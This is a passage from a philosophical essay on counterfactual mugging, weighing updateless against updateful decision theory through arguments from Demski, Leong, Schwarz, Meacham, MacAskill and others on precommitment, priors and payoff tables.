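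McClennen allowed this by giving up the requirement that an agent treat its remaining options as if they had no history. He called that requirement separability, using the word for a property of how agents choose. Whether a *problem* is separable depends instead on its payoffs, and a resolute agent can violate McClennen's requirement in a separable problem such as Raiffa's urn.

A resolute agent who heard of Omega's deal before the toss could plan to pay and then pay without a contract. But Nesov's agent first hears of the deal after the coin lands tails, so it has no earlier plan to follow. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* distinguishes resolute choice, which concerns an agent's loyalty to an earlier plan, from updateless choice, which concerns the standpoint from which it selects a policy. McClennen's account of resolute choice thus leaves open why Nesov's agent should act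 as if it had planned to pay.

His argument for resoluteness also has less force against a refuser than against a myopic agent. The myopic agent gets a dollar less whether it wins or loses, which anyone would count as a fault. A refuser does worse than a payer on heads but $100 better on tails. To call the payer's plan better overall, we have to rank the two plans as they looked before the toss and use that ranking to make the choice on tails, as premise 2 requires.

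### Schwarz on planning and implementing

The underlying question in this debate is whether an agent that could rationally choose a plan must also be able to rationally carry it out. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the answer is no. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a post about Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he discusses a case of Ahmed's called Newcomb Insurance. A very reliable predictor has put $100 in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The second box is empty. After choosing, but before opening either box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

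| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A causal decision theorist choosing among whole plans would reject those that bet "right", because the fourth row beats the first in both columns and the second beats the third. Yet when the time comes to bet, an agent who has made a definite choice of boxes and trusts the predictor should bet "right", even though its desires have not changed and it has learned nothing new about the prediction.

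Ahmed counts this against causal decision theory. Schwarz replies that comparing whole plans misrepresents the agent's situation by treating two choices as though the agent controlled both at once. When choosing a box, the agent should regard its later bet much as it would regard another person's act. He accepts that the version of causal decision theory he favours recommends taking one box and betting "right", for a likely $125, even though the agent knows that taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would have paid $175.

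Schwarz's diagnosis also applies to counterfactual mugging, though that is not his subject. Before the toss, an agent who can bind itself controls which policy Omega will find. After tails, it controls only whether it hands over $100, so the table of policies includes a choice it no longer has. This gives the refuser a reason to reject premise 2 beyond the refusal itself, but the reason depends on a causal view of control. Updateless decision theorists reject that view and hold that the agent on tails still determines what Omega would have done on heads. A refuser could accept this and still ask why the heads branch should count.

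## The reply that the average is taken before the coin is seen

A refuser who has seen tails asks why heads should still count. Demski answers that the people debating the case haven't seen tails. Omega hasn't tossed a coin for them, and if it ever does, the coin could land either way. So they can average over both branches for the same reason anyone averages over uncertain outcomes.

### Demski's argument

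Demski made his case piecemeal in the exchange with Leong. In order, the steps are:

1. We do decision theory ahead of time, to guide what we do later.
2. Anyone considering counterfactual mugging now has no evidence about how the coin would land, so heads and tails each get a probability of one half.
3. By those probabilities a policy of paying is worth $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so we should want our later selves to pay.
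4. If an agent's preferences stay the same, it should not drop a plan on hearing news that the plan already allowed for.
5. An agent who sees tails should therefore pay.

The probabilities in step 2 assume that the agent does meet Omega. A reader might put the chance of that at one in a million, in which case the advice "pay if asked" is worth

0.000001 × $4,950,

or about half a cent. The advice to refuse is still worth nothing, so paying remains the better plan however unlikely the meeting is.

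Demski illustrates step 4 with a trip to the grocery store. If you set out for the store, learn that it is closed, and go home, you aren't being inconsistent. But it would be strange to decide that you should go *even if the store is closed*, and then turn back when you learn that it is. An updateful agent who hears of Omega's deal in advance does something similar. It wants its later self to pay if the coin lands tails, but it refuses to pay when the coin lands tails.

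He admitted that many details of the argument fail for agents with limited reasoning ability. That had made him pessimistic about updateless theories, although he still thought it right to pay.

### How the argument avoids the circle

The disputed part of premise 2 was that the prior average should still guide an agent who has learned which branch is actual. Demski's first three steps don't use that claim. They require the refuser only to average over outcomes that its present evidence leaves open, as it does whenever it buys insurance. The probabilities of one half reflect what the evaluator actually knows, and using them doesn't involve restoring the old probability of a branch it has ruled out.

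If step 1 is right, Leong's complaint that the average includes counterfactual branches does not apply, because no branch is counterfactual yet when the person calculates the average. Demski pointed out that this argument works on the audience Leong cares about. Someone who starts as an updateful reasoner and asks today how to act in future muggings will conclude by their own method that they should pay.

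Step 4 then has to supply the inference from the plan to the act, as premise 2 did. The grocery store example supports that step less than it seems to, because the problem is separable, meaning that what happens to you if the store is closed depends only on what you do if it is closed. Updateful agents also keep to their plans in separable problems, apart from ties. A refuser can say that step 4 sounds right because it holds in nearly every situation we have met, but that it fails when the planned act pays off only in some other branch.

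Demski also argued that an agent who plans to pay and then refuses must have changed its preferences, and that preferences ought to be more stable. But the refuser wants money both before and after the toss. The value it puts on paying changes because it learns that the $10,000 is no longer available.

A reader who has never met Omega can also work out today what handing over the money would be worth if the coin landed tails. The answer is −$100, and it comes from the same present beliefs as the $4,950, so we can't choose between the two figures just by thinking ahead. The $4,950 is relevant to choosing a policy, and the −$100 to choosing the best act on tails. Demski uses the first figure because of what he takes decision theory to be for, so the argument depends heavily on step 1.

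### The agent who has had no time to prepare

Leong did not object to committing to pay in future muggings, which he said were not a difficult problem. He asked about an agent who is facing Omega now and, as Nesov's story stipulates, never had the chance to commit. Such an agent might grant that it would have committed to paying and still ask why a commitment it never made should matter.

One of Demski's answers is that an agent may have thought about such cases in general, and decided to pay, before it meets its first one. That is true of some agents, and Leong himself suggested that an agent could do this even if someone had arranged the mugging before the agent existed. But this answer doesn't cover an agent that has never thought about such cases.

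Another reply is about the people judging the case. Demski was willing to imagine an unprepared agent as an exercise, but he said that those doing the exercise are still thinking ahead and should learn from it which ways of thinking led to better outcomes. These readers don't yet know how the coin will land, so they can become payers in time to benefit. But the agent in the story has already seen tails, and is asking whether it has any reason to pay $100.

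Demski also thought it was a mistake to consider tails on its own, because without the possibility of heads there would be no bargain, only a stranger asking for $100. Leong replied that the story needs heads only as a counterfactual possibility, and that he was asking about the relevance of such possibilities.

### Whether the definition does the work

Leong called step 1 "effectively an attempt at proof-by-definition". If decision theory means planning in advance, then the best advance plan is right by definition, and a refuser can say they were asking a different question.

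Demski regarded it as a fact about the world, not a definition, that people do this kind of thinking ahead of time. He conceded that his argument would make no sense if they generally did it to settle a decision already in front of them. The fact is hard to dispute, but we can't infer from it what makes an act rational. Meacham, for instance, treats standard decision theory as an account of which acts one ought to perform, not of how one ought to reason when deciding. On that view, there is an answer to what an agent should do on tails whether or not anyone has thought about it beforehand.

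Demski anticipated this. He wrote that if something else is called "the right decision theory", he would be curious to know what it is, but he doubted that he would lose interest in his own subject. This is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but he and the refuser may still have answered different questions.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) makes a related complaint about Hintze's 2014 argument that updateless decision theory succeeds more than its rivals. He objects that this conclusion follows trivially once Hintze defines success as expected utility judged in advance.

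Leong also thought that Demski had conflated thinking before acting with thinking before learning how the coin landed. Nesov's agent may spend an hour considering Omega's request before it acts, but it knows throughout that the coin landed tails. The remark surprised Demski, who felt that the two kinds of thinking coincided in this case. They do coincide for someone reading about Omega at home, but the agent in the story does all its thinking after it learns the result.

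### Agents that learn

These replies rest on a view about where agents come from. Demski thinks it unreasonable to imagine an agent that springs from nothing, faces a single problem and vanishes. A real agent evolved, was built or learned how to act, and he sees no principled difference between those processes and the agent thinking ahead. Before judging what an agent does, he also wants a plausible account of how it became confident that it was facing Omega.

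On this view, an agent that refuses a few muggings and then settles on paying is like any learner that makes mistakes at first. Demski would say only that it should not keep refusing forever. An agent that faces one isolated problem and has learned nothing "can do anything at all".

Leong said this sounded much like admitting that an agent who is mugged only once may refuse. Demski agreed, and added that on the same terms the agent may do anything else. Leong then objected that an agent can learn about a situation without having been in it, by watching others or hearing from a source it has found trustworthy. An agent could therefore understand Omega's offer perfectly and still face it only once. Demski answered that a learning agent would handle the new case by generalising from similar ones, so a single mugging would be much like one of a series.

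Demski gives up a good deal here. Nesov's case has one mugging and no preparation, and if no verdict is possible about an agent with nothing to draw on, then we can't criticise such an agent for refusing. A series of muggings, on the other hand, gives the agent a reason to pay that has nothing to do with counterfactual branches. Over 100 tosses with 50 heads, a payer would end up with

50 × $10,000 − 50 × $100 = $495,000,

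all of it in the actual world, while a refuser would have nothing. Generalising from the series to a single mugging means treating the single case as though it had this feature, and it doesn't.

Not every learner would come to pay, either. A learner that judges each act by what follows it would learn to refuse, because handing over $100 always leaves it $100 poorer, and the $10,000 turns up on occasions when it has done nothing. A learner has to compare whole policies over many tosses to discover that paying is profitable. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward. Under some assumptions, programs that learn by estimating the value of their acts can settle only on a policy that still looks best to an agent already following it. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking both boxes. The result counts against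 the idea that learning alone would lead agents to the choices Demski favours, though it does not cover counterfactual mugging.

### What the price of a contract shows

Before the toss, an updateful agent that expects to refuse on tails would pay up to $4,950 for Nesov's contract. Demski thinks a decision procedure has a mark against it if an agent using it wants to stop its later self from doing so. He adds that highly capable agents would not need the contract, because they would change how they decide. Leong accepted this as a point against the updateful procedure, but not a conclusive one. He said it might persuade someone to part with $100, but perhaps not to accept torture.

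The updateful procedure is not what Meacham, following Brian Skyrms, calls *self-recommending* here. A rule is self-recommending from a given standpoint if it ranks the behaviour of its own followers among the best available. Meacham excludes agents who expect to lose information, change their values, or break the rule, since no rule should have to endorse their future conduct. Even then, neither evidential nor causal decision theory is always self-recommending. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential agent takes both whatever it sees, and followers of the theory usually leave with $1,000. Yet before seeing the boxes, the agent would prefer to be someone who takes one box regardless, since such people usually leave with $1 million. Meacham regards this kind of failure as a prima facie reason to look for another rule.

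But the contract's value to the agent changes once the agent sees the coin. Suppose the agent signs and the coin lands tails. The agent would then pay up to $100 to get out of the contract, because keeping it means losing $100. Both this price and the one it would have paid for the contract before the toss are right given what the agent knew at the time. Neither gives an agent that never signed a reason to act as if it had.

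In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a case in which a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people, and would probably have left you alone if you were the kind of person who refuses. Before the threat, you would have benefited a lot from being unable to pay. Now that the threat has come, Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, because a life without the blackmail is no longer one of your options. Functional decision theory implies that you should refuse. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

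Meacham's work offers a reason to doubt the contract argument and a way to revive it. Against Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's defence of standard theory, Meacham objects that an agent who can bind itself has extra options, and so faces a different decision problem. The objection applies equally to Nesov's case, because what an agent would buy when offered a contract doesn't determine what it should do when nobody has offered one.

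Yet Meacham also describes *cohesive decision theory*, a rule that tells an agent to do whatever it would have bound itself to do based on its initial beliefs. The agent needs no contract, willpower or earlier plan. If its initial beliefs left open how the coin would land, it pays Omega.

He takes the rule seriously because it gives intuitively correct answers, including in cases where following standard theory leads to disaster. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth having whatever she does about the others, so by standard theory she should take every one. But taking infinitely many gets her expelled from Eden, which leaves her nine units of utility worse off than if she had taken none. Cohesive decision theory allows her to stop. This case supports the rule well, but Eve actually suffers her loss. A refuser who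 sees tails is $100 better off than a payer who sees tails, so anyone whose intuition favours refusing can accept the rule's answer about Eve and reject its answer about Omega.

### Committing without an updateless theory

The contract argument also gives less reason to adopt an updateless theory than its defenders suppose. DiGiovanni points out that causal decision theorists can precommit too, so an agent can get the benefits of committing without adopting an updateless theory. And the agent commits in order to affect how others behave, which gives it no reason to pay in a mugging that it finds itself in with no earlier chance to influence anyone.

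A reader with the username interstice replied that an agent who can't foresee a particular mugging still has a reason to commit broadly to paying in all such situations. If it does, it will act much as an updateless agent would, and if it doesn't, it can expect to end up with less. DiGiovanni answered that an agent benefits from being the kind that others treat well once they have observed it, which is different from doing what *would* have influenced them if it had been given the chance.

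*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes that everyone make a broad commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. This covers unforeseen cases, including new muggings, because the agent works out at the time which precommitment would have been best and acts on it. The proposal keeps the ordinary theory of rational choice, accepting that paying on tails may be irrational even though it was sensible to become someone who pays.

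The post offers this as a way to persuade sceptics, though its author does not think it ultimately works. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, objected in the comments that we should not concede that we should make our future selves irrational until we have ruled out a theory on which we do what is rational at all times. The concession is large because it grants what the refuser says about an agent who has made no commitment.

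Such a commitment also comes too late for some predictions. As Meacham notes, a causal decision theorist would still take both boxes if Newcomb's predictor made the prediction before the agent was born. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* argues that this is a minor problem for human beings because nobody has been predicting us accurately enough for it to matter.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, doubts that the broad commitment is a good bet. He imagines a demon who puts $1 million in a closed box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. An open box next to it holds $1,000, and everyone facing the demon takes both boxes. Those committed to taking one box in the original problem get $1,000, and the rest get $1,001,000. Schwarz argues that we can't say which disposition will do better unless we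 know which kind of predictor we are more likely to meet.

The possibility of No-mega, who rewards people who are disposed to refuse Omega, raises the same doubt about committing to pay. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people often reward one another for being trustworthy, while demons who punish it are rare. That may be true, but then the value of committing depends on what the world is like, and the commitment still has to be made before the coin is seen.

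### The argument from designing an agent

Leong's question also drew on a remark by the LessWrong reader cousin_it, who prefers to ask first which decision theory we would program into an AI that others might copy or whose source code they might inspect, and then which of our conclusions also apply to people. Leong thought this was a good point, but noted that someone could set up a mugging before the AI existed. He also wanted to understand what a decision is, whether or not the answer was useful for building anything.

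Demski thinks the designer's reasoning also applies to people, because working out in the abstract how to make good decisions is much like working out how a benevolent AI should make them. He describes a chain in which programmers design a program, the program learns a strategy, and the strategy selects an act. A perfect predictor can foresee the whole chain, so it hardly matters at which link the reasoning that leads to paying takes place. He considers a person deciding what to do to be another link in the chain.

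A designer who works before the toss and wants the machine to make money should build one that pays. The designer doesn't yet know how the coin will land, so this conclusion isn't circular, and an updateful designer would reach it too. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to ask which rule an engineer should give an agent to help it do well over its lifetime. He adds that the answer depends on the agent's environment, since an engineer would be unwise to install functional decision theory in a world where someone punishes agents for using it.

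Schwarz also observes that an engineer can often get the desired behaviour by changing what the agent cares about. An agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer even if it follows causal decision theory, because it would rather be exposed than submit. A designer could likewise build an updateful agent that pays on tails because it minds breaking faith with Omega more than losing $100. The designer's wish for a machine that pays therefore doesn't show that paying is rational for an agent who cares only about money.

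The designer's advice also depends on what the designer knows. A designer who already knows the coin landed tails would build an agent that refuses to pay, and so save $100. Demski accepts this, and says that only "parents" who already knew the outcome would have a motive to create an agent that takes it for granted. Nesov's agent also knows the outcome, so a defender of paying has to explain why the agent should follow instructions from a designer who didn't know it.

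## Which prior standpoint, and why it should bind the agent now

Anyone who takes the average "before the coin is seen" also has to decide what else the evaluator knows at that point. Many states of information leave out the coin's result, but not all of them give heads and tails equal weight, and on some, refusing has the higher average payoff.

### Where the one half comes from

Nesov's coin is deterministic, so the weight of one half reflects the beliefs of someone who knows that Omega tossed a fair coin but not how it landed. Nesov's agent was never in that position, because it heard about the toss and the result together. To get the one half, we have to ask what the agent would have believed if Omega had told it about the toss but not the result.

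Choosing the prior standpoint is easy with a fair coin. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (MBlume, 2009) describes a harder case. An urn holds one marble, either red or blue. If it is blue, Omega asks the agent for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives the agent 1,000 units, provided the agent would have paid on blue. The agent has spent much of its life trying to work out the colour, and its probability estimate has risen and fallen. Other people have been running a prediction market on the marble, with the price serving as a probability, and Omega now shows the agent a chart of past prices. MBlume asks which probability the agent should use in its calculation.

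The stakes are equal, so the answer depends entirely on that probability. If q is the prior probability of red, paying has an average of

1,000q − 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000(2q − 1),

which is positive only when q is above one half. Suppose the agent put red at 60 per cent when it was twenty and at 45 per cent when it was forty, while the market last stood at 30 per cent. Paying is then worth 200, −100 or −400. All three estimates come from before Omega revealed the colour.

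One reader said the agent should use all the information it has, as it always does. But that information now includes that the marble is blue, so paying is worth −1,000. Another reader replied that the calculation needs a probability from a point of view that isn't the agent's own, and that the "tricky part" is saying what information that point of view includes. This reader pointed out that courts face a similar problem with hindsight. A court deciding whether an accident was foreseeable has to set aside its knowledge that the accident happened, but it can go by what the defendant could have known when they acted. The same standard wouldn't help Nesov's agent, which already knows the coin landed tails when it acts.

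A third reader thought MBlume's example showed that people who pay Omega hadn't derived their answer from a general theory, but had tried both answers and kept the one they could endorse before and after the toss. If so, they decided to pay before they chose the standpoint, and the coin's one-half probability can't be their reason for paying.

### What No-mega does to the average

Paying, as Demski advises, has the higher average payoff however unlikely a meeting with Omega is, but only if nothing else in the calculation rewards people for refusing. No-mega, from the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, rewards them. If a box holds either Omega or No-mega, then before anyone opens it, paying has the higher average only if the chance of No-mega is below 99/299, or about 0.33. If that chance is one half, refusing has the higher average.

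| What the evaluator knows | Average for paying | Average for refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the odds on the box | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| Omega came out | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Omega came out and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

The better policy changes twice as the agent learns more, and each row is correct for the information it uses. Paying is the better policy only in the middle row, where the evaluator takes account of who came out of the box but ignores how the coin landed. Anyone who defends paying by saying that agents shouldn't update on what they observe has to explain why this agent should update on seeing Omega.

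A reader in the thread posed a dilemma for the payers. They could use the prior from before the agent knew which being it would meet, which the reader thought obviously wrong. Or they could use everything the agent now knows, including that the coin landed tails, in which case paying only loses money. One reply was that Omega's presence is given in the problem, but the tails result is given too.

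A better reply was that an agent who sees Omega has little reason to think that No-mega is also watching. If No-mega might be, the agent should also allow for a "Metanomega", which rewards people who would pay. No-mega and Metanomega would cancel out if they were equally likely and paid the same amount. This could justify paying, but it depends on an estimate of how common each kind of being is. If the agent considers only Omega and No-mega, paying has the better average only if Omega is at least slightly more than twice as likely as No-mega. One reader sympathetic to updateless decision theory thought Omega and No-mega were about equally likely to exist, in which case the agent should refuse.

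### When a digit of pi replaces the coin

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega asks the agent for $100 because the digit is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would pay in the even case. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit might bet at even odds on whether it is odd or even. But the digit could never have been different, and the agent could in principle have worked it out without observing anything. Uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

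A commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if the digit of pi were replaced by the 10,000th positive integer, by the smallest non-negative integer, or just by "0". The digit of pi is as fixed as these numbers and only takes more work to find. Anyone who would pay in the pi case but refuse in the others has to say how much arithmetic the evaluator has already done.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues that consistency may leave no stopping point in the move to earlier priors. An AI has to write a program that will face Omega's offer over the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to, and the AI collects whatever the program wins. Writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should accept, even though the program may know the digit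 by the time it has to pay. If the AI is to treat itself as it treats the program, it needs a prior about mathematics that no later calculation can change. It would then keep paying even when the answer was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

Demski did not go that far, but he conceded to Leong that even on an updateless theory, how much information should go into the prior is partly subjective. Refusing a mugging over the first digit of pi seemed sensible to him. He said an agent mugged over the fifth digit might pay or refuse, and we couldn't call either choice absolutely right or wrong.

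This concession helps the refuser. An agent knows that pi starts with 3 long before it thinks about Omega, so it is natural to include that fact in its prior. But Nesov's agent also knows that the coin landed tails before it can think about the deal. To include the digit but leave out the coin result, Demski needs a rule for when to stop adding facts to the prior.

In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), one reader proposed such a rule, under which agents should update on their calculations but not on their observations. An agent following it would pay in a mugging decided by a coin, but would refuse in one decided by a digit of pi once it had calculated the digit. The reader liked the rule because it never penalises clear thinking, and expected mathematical muggings to be rare anyway. The reply was that there is no sharp line between learning by calculation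 and learning by observation, a point the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. Someone who looks the digit up in a printed table, for example, seems to be doing some of each. The reader wasn't convinced, and thought we could count whatever an agent works out internally as calculation. But even if the line were sharp, the rule would give someone who refuses to pay no reason to stop updating on observations in particular.

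### Proposals for fixing the standpoint

One candidate is the moment when the agent adopts the updateless theory. Demski describes a causal decision theorist who rewrites itself to become updateless, and says that it settles then which muggings it will pay in. This standpoint isn't arbitrary, since it consists of beliefs the agent actually held when it made the change, and it doesn't assume that the agent should pay. But it supports refusing in the disputed case. Nesov's agent has seen tails before it adopts the theory, so if it became updateless at that point, it would refuse this request and pay only in muggings that depend on later coin tosses.

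We could go back further, to what the agent's makers knew. Programmers who finished their work last year knew nothing about today's coin, so their machine would pay. But suppose two workshops build identical machines after the coin has landed, and an engineer in one workshop saw it land. Both machines have the same memories and hear the same words from Omega, yet by this standard the machine whose engineer saw the coin should refuse and the other should pay. Natural selection shaped humans, but it has no beliefs about coins, so we would have to invent some and could choose ones that favor either paying or refusing. Even when an agent has real makers, this standard doesn't explain why an agent that knows the result should defer to people who didn't.

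Meacham looks for a standpoint that depends less on accidents of history. His cohesive decision theory tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do given its initial beliefs, and he considers three ways to read "initial". The literal reading uses the first beliefs the agent ever had. He finds this uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to use those rather than, say, its last. He also describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent starts out knowing what is in the boxes, and so takes both boxes even if it can bind itself. Likewise, an agent that came into existence knowing that the coin landed tails would refuse Omega's request.

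Meacham prefers a second reading, in which the initial beliefs are "ur-priors", the degrees of belief the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. A third reading, which Dennis Whitcomb suggested to him, uses the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

An ur-prior, the credences an agent would have with no evidence at all, is a natural place to stop, and nobody chose it to get a particular answer about Omega. But going back that far removes the agent's evidence that its world contains Omega and not No-mega, as well as its evidence of how the coin landed. If the ur-prior gave the two beings equal weight, and no others mattered, the agent would be in the first row of the table and should refuse. Philosophers who think there is only one correct ur-prior would have to say how much weight it gives to No-mega. Others let ur-priors differ from person to person, in which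 case some people should pay and others refuse. In the pi case, the answer depends on whether an ideal subject has already done all the mathematics. So using the ur-prior doesn't assume that the agent should pay, but it may not support paying either.

Meacham also has a version for agents who don't know what their initial beliefs were. They average over the possibilities, using their current beliefs. Suppose an agent is 80 per cent sure that it started out giving heads and tails equal weight, and 20 per cent sure that it started out certain of tails. Paying is then worth

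0.8 × $4,950 − 0.2 × $100 = $3,940,

so the agent should pay.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should follow its initial beliefs instead of its current ones. He answers that they beg the question if they assume the reasonable act is whatever standard decision theory prescribes. If cohesive decision theory defines what is reasonable, an agent who follows it is already being reasonable by its current beliefs. This blocks the objection but gives someone who refuses to pay Omega no reason to switch. Meacham's positive argument, which doesn't rely on average payoff, is that we should accept a version of the theory to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively correct. But people's intuitions about Omega conflict, and if we choose an initial standpoint because it makes the agent pay, we can't then cite that standpoint as evidence that the agent should pay.

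A fourth proposal allows the prior to change. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin discuss agents who have failed to think of a relevant possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely. When such an agent becomes aware of the possibility, it forms a new prior that includes it and judges its plan again. A comment on the paper's LessWrong version gives the example of Alice, who is considering committing to an aggressive move against another player. She can set aside some probability that all her specific hypotheses about the other player are wrong. But if she later thinks of a specific new one, she still has to decide whether to judge her commitment as she would have before or as she would now.

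This proposal suits Nesov's agent better than the others because the agent had never thought of Omega's deal. Once it hears of the deal, it can form a prior in which the coin might land either way, and pay. But it learns in the same conversation that the coin landed tails, so it has to add the new possibilities to its prior while leaving out which one is actual. It leaves that out by following the updateless rule, so the proposal can't be used to argue for that rule. Macé and colleagues are extending updatelessness rather than trying to persuade a refuser, so this doesn't count against them.

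The longer an agent keeps using a prior, the more money it can lose. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, opens with a case in which Omega mugs the agent repeatedly over a single coin flip. If each request comes with the usual offer, agreeing to it raises the agent's average payoff under the prior by $4,950, so the fiftieth request looks as good as the first. By then the agent has paid $4,900, and it will never get any money back because the coin has already landed tails. If each request had its own toss, some would land heads and Omega would pay the agent.

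*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that the choice of what to update on is a "free parameter", with infinitely many theories between updating on everything and updating on nothing. An agent that learns everything before deciding which information to use still faces this choice, because it is updating if that decision depends on everything it has learned and being updateless if it doesn't. An agent that fixes its prior after three seconds' thought is stuck with any mistakes it made in that time. If it waits, it may learn something that makes it lose the benefits of committing earlier.

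The post illustrates this with the trillionth digit of pi. An agent would want to use the digit if a quiz host asked for it, but ignore it if Omega asked for $100. An agent with a list of every situation it would face could settle each one in advance, but agents rarely have such a list. They must estimate, from some standpoint they already occupy, which information will help them and which will hurt them. A defender who recommends a standpoint because it leads to better results on average therefore needs another standpoint from which to take that average.

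### Why an imagined standpoint should count

Even if we could agree on the right standpoint, Nesov's agent never occupied it. One reader in Nesov's thread argued that this doesn't matter. In the reader's example, Omega says it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. If you want to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens, the reader said, you had better do X when Y happens.

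Another reader answered that in Nesov's case the coin has already landed. A third wondered whether the principle was about human habits or was just true by definition, since someone who doesn't do X when Y happens isn't the sort of person who does X when Y happens. If it is a definition, it explains what being a payer involves but not why an agent who has seen tails should still want to be one. The agent would have wanted to be a payer before the toss because the coin might have landed heads.

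Others appeal to consistency. In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a decision theory counts as dynamically stable if its followers act the same way whether or not they can commit in advance. Updateless agents pass this test and updateful agents fail it. One reader thought this sounded "a bit question-begging" and asked whether instability was a fault. A refuser would say it isn't, since learning that heads didn't happen is a good reason to change one's mind. Yudkowsky wrote in the same comments that the updateless mind denies that rational choice ever meant doing what is best in one's own branch. This states the updateless view clearly but doesn't give the refuser a reason to accept it.

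The best-known imagined standpoint is the political philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles for their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or what talents they will have. *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares this with counterfactual mugging. In his example, a poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Before that, the poor person had resolved to give charity if he became rich, provided he predicted that the other would have done the same for him. Alexander suggests that people who would pay in a counterfactual mugging might agree to give here too. But he admits that they would have to ignore some complications, such as whether the poor person can predict anyone's thoughts, and whether he made his resolution before he knew he was poor.

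Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, and on Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that you would have agreed on Monday. Nesov's agent is in much the same position. It would have accepted Omega's deal before the toss, but nobody offered it the deal then, and it now knows that accepting would cost it $100.

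Dworkin still thought that imagined agreements could draw attention to some other reason. He described two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing from the deck. One says they would both have agreed beforehand to abandon the hand if this happened. They made no such agreement, but abandoning the hand is clearly fair, and only a player who expected to win it would object.

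Rawls had a reason of this kind for his veil of ignorance. He thought it unfair for people to shape society's rules around their own good luck, so he had them choose the rules without knowing their place in society. He also used fairness to decide how much to hide. People behind the veil still know general facts about economics and psychology, because these don't help anyone to favour themselves.

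A defender of paying needs a similar reason for hiding the coin's result, but not Omega's presence, from the agent. Fairness doesn't supply one, because Nesov's agent cares only about money and nobody in the actual branch is worse off if it refuses. The agent could owe something to itself in the heads branch only if that branch still counted. (Whether that branch might contain a real or simulated person is a separate question.) Rawls's own method wouldn't make the agent pay either. He thought that people behind the veil would protect themselves against the worst position instead of maximising the average. A payer could lose $100 and a refuser can't lose anything, so an agent who chose that way before the toss would refuse.

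## Whether the refuser's standard is circular as well

When Leong said that the average includes worlds the agent knows it isn't in, Demski asked why that was a problem. He could see only one reason, which was that Leong was already judging the choice by everything the agent knows, and whether to judge it that way is the point in dispute. So the refuser's choice to leave out the heads branch begs the question if the choice to count it does when someone defends paying.

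The refuser's argument has the same form as the defender's:

- After Omega reports tails, refusing has a higher expected payoff than paying.
- An agent should do whatever has the highest expected payoff given everything it has observed.
- An agent who sees tails should therefore refuse.

Nobody disputes the comparison between $0 and −$100. The second line, which we can call the refuser's premise, is the updateful rule itself. People who think the agent should pay reject that rule because of cases like this one, so the refuser's premise fails the same test as premise 2.

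A refuser might rely instead on a narrower premise, which William MacAskill (2019) calls Guaranteed Payoffs in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. Nesov's agent is certain of both once it has seen tails, so under the principle it should keep the $100.

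MacAskill illustrates the principle with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and an agent who takes it will burn to death. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in Left if and only if she expected the agent to take Right, and she errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She wrote a note saying she expected the agent to take Right. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take Left, and MacAskill thinks no plausible theory could have that implication.

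The prior average does favour Left. Suppose the agent would count its death as a loss of $10 billion. A policy of taking Left then has an average cost of

10⁻²⁴ × $10,000,000,000 = $0.00000000000001,

while a policy of taking Right costs about $100. Demski replied to MacAskill that rejecting Left is like rejecting a good bet because it sometimes loses. A gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one and lost may complain that it now looks foolish, but it was still the right bet. The comparison is not exact, because the gambler has nothing left to decide, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take Right.

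Guaranteed Payoffs is very plausible, and it holds in every separable problem. But updateless agents also take the better act in those problems, ties aside, so our experience with such problems doesn't favour the principle over its rival. The two sides disagree only about cases like Bomb and counterfactual mugging, where a payer will deny that the principle holds.

### Theories that approve of themselves

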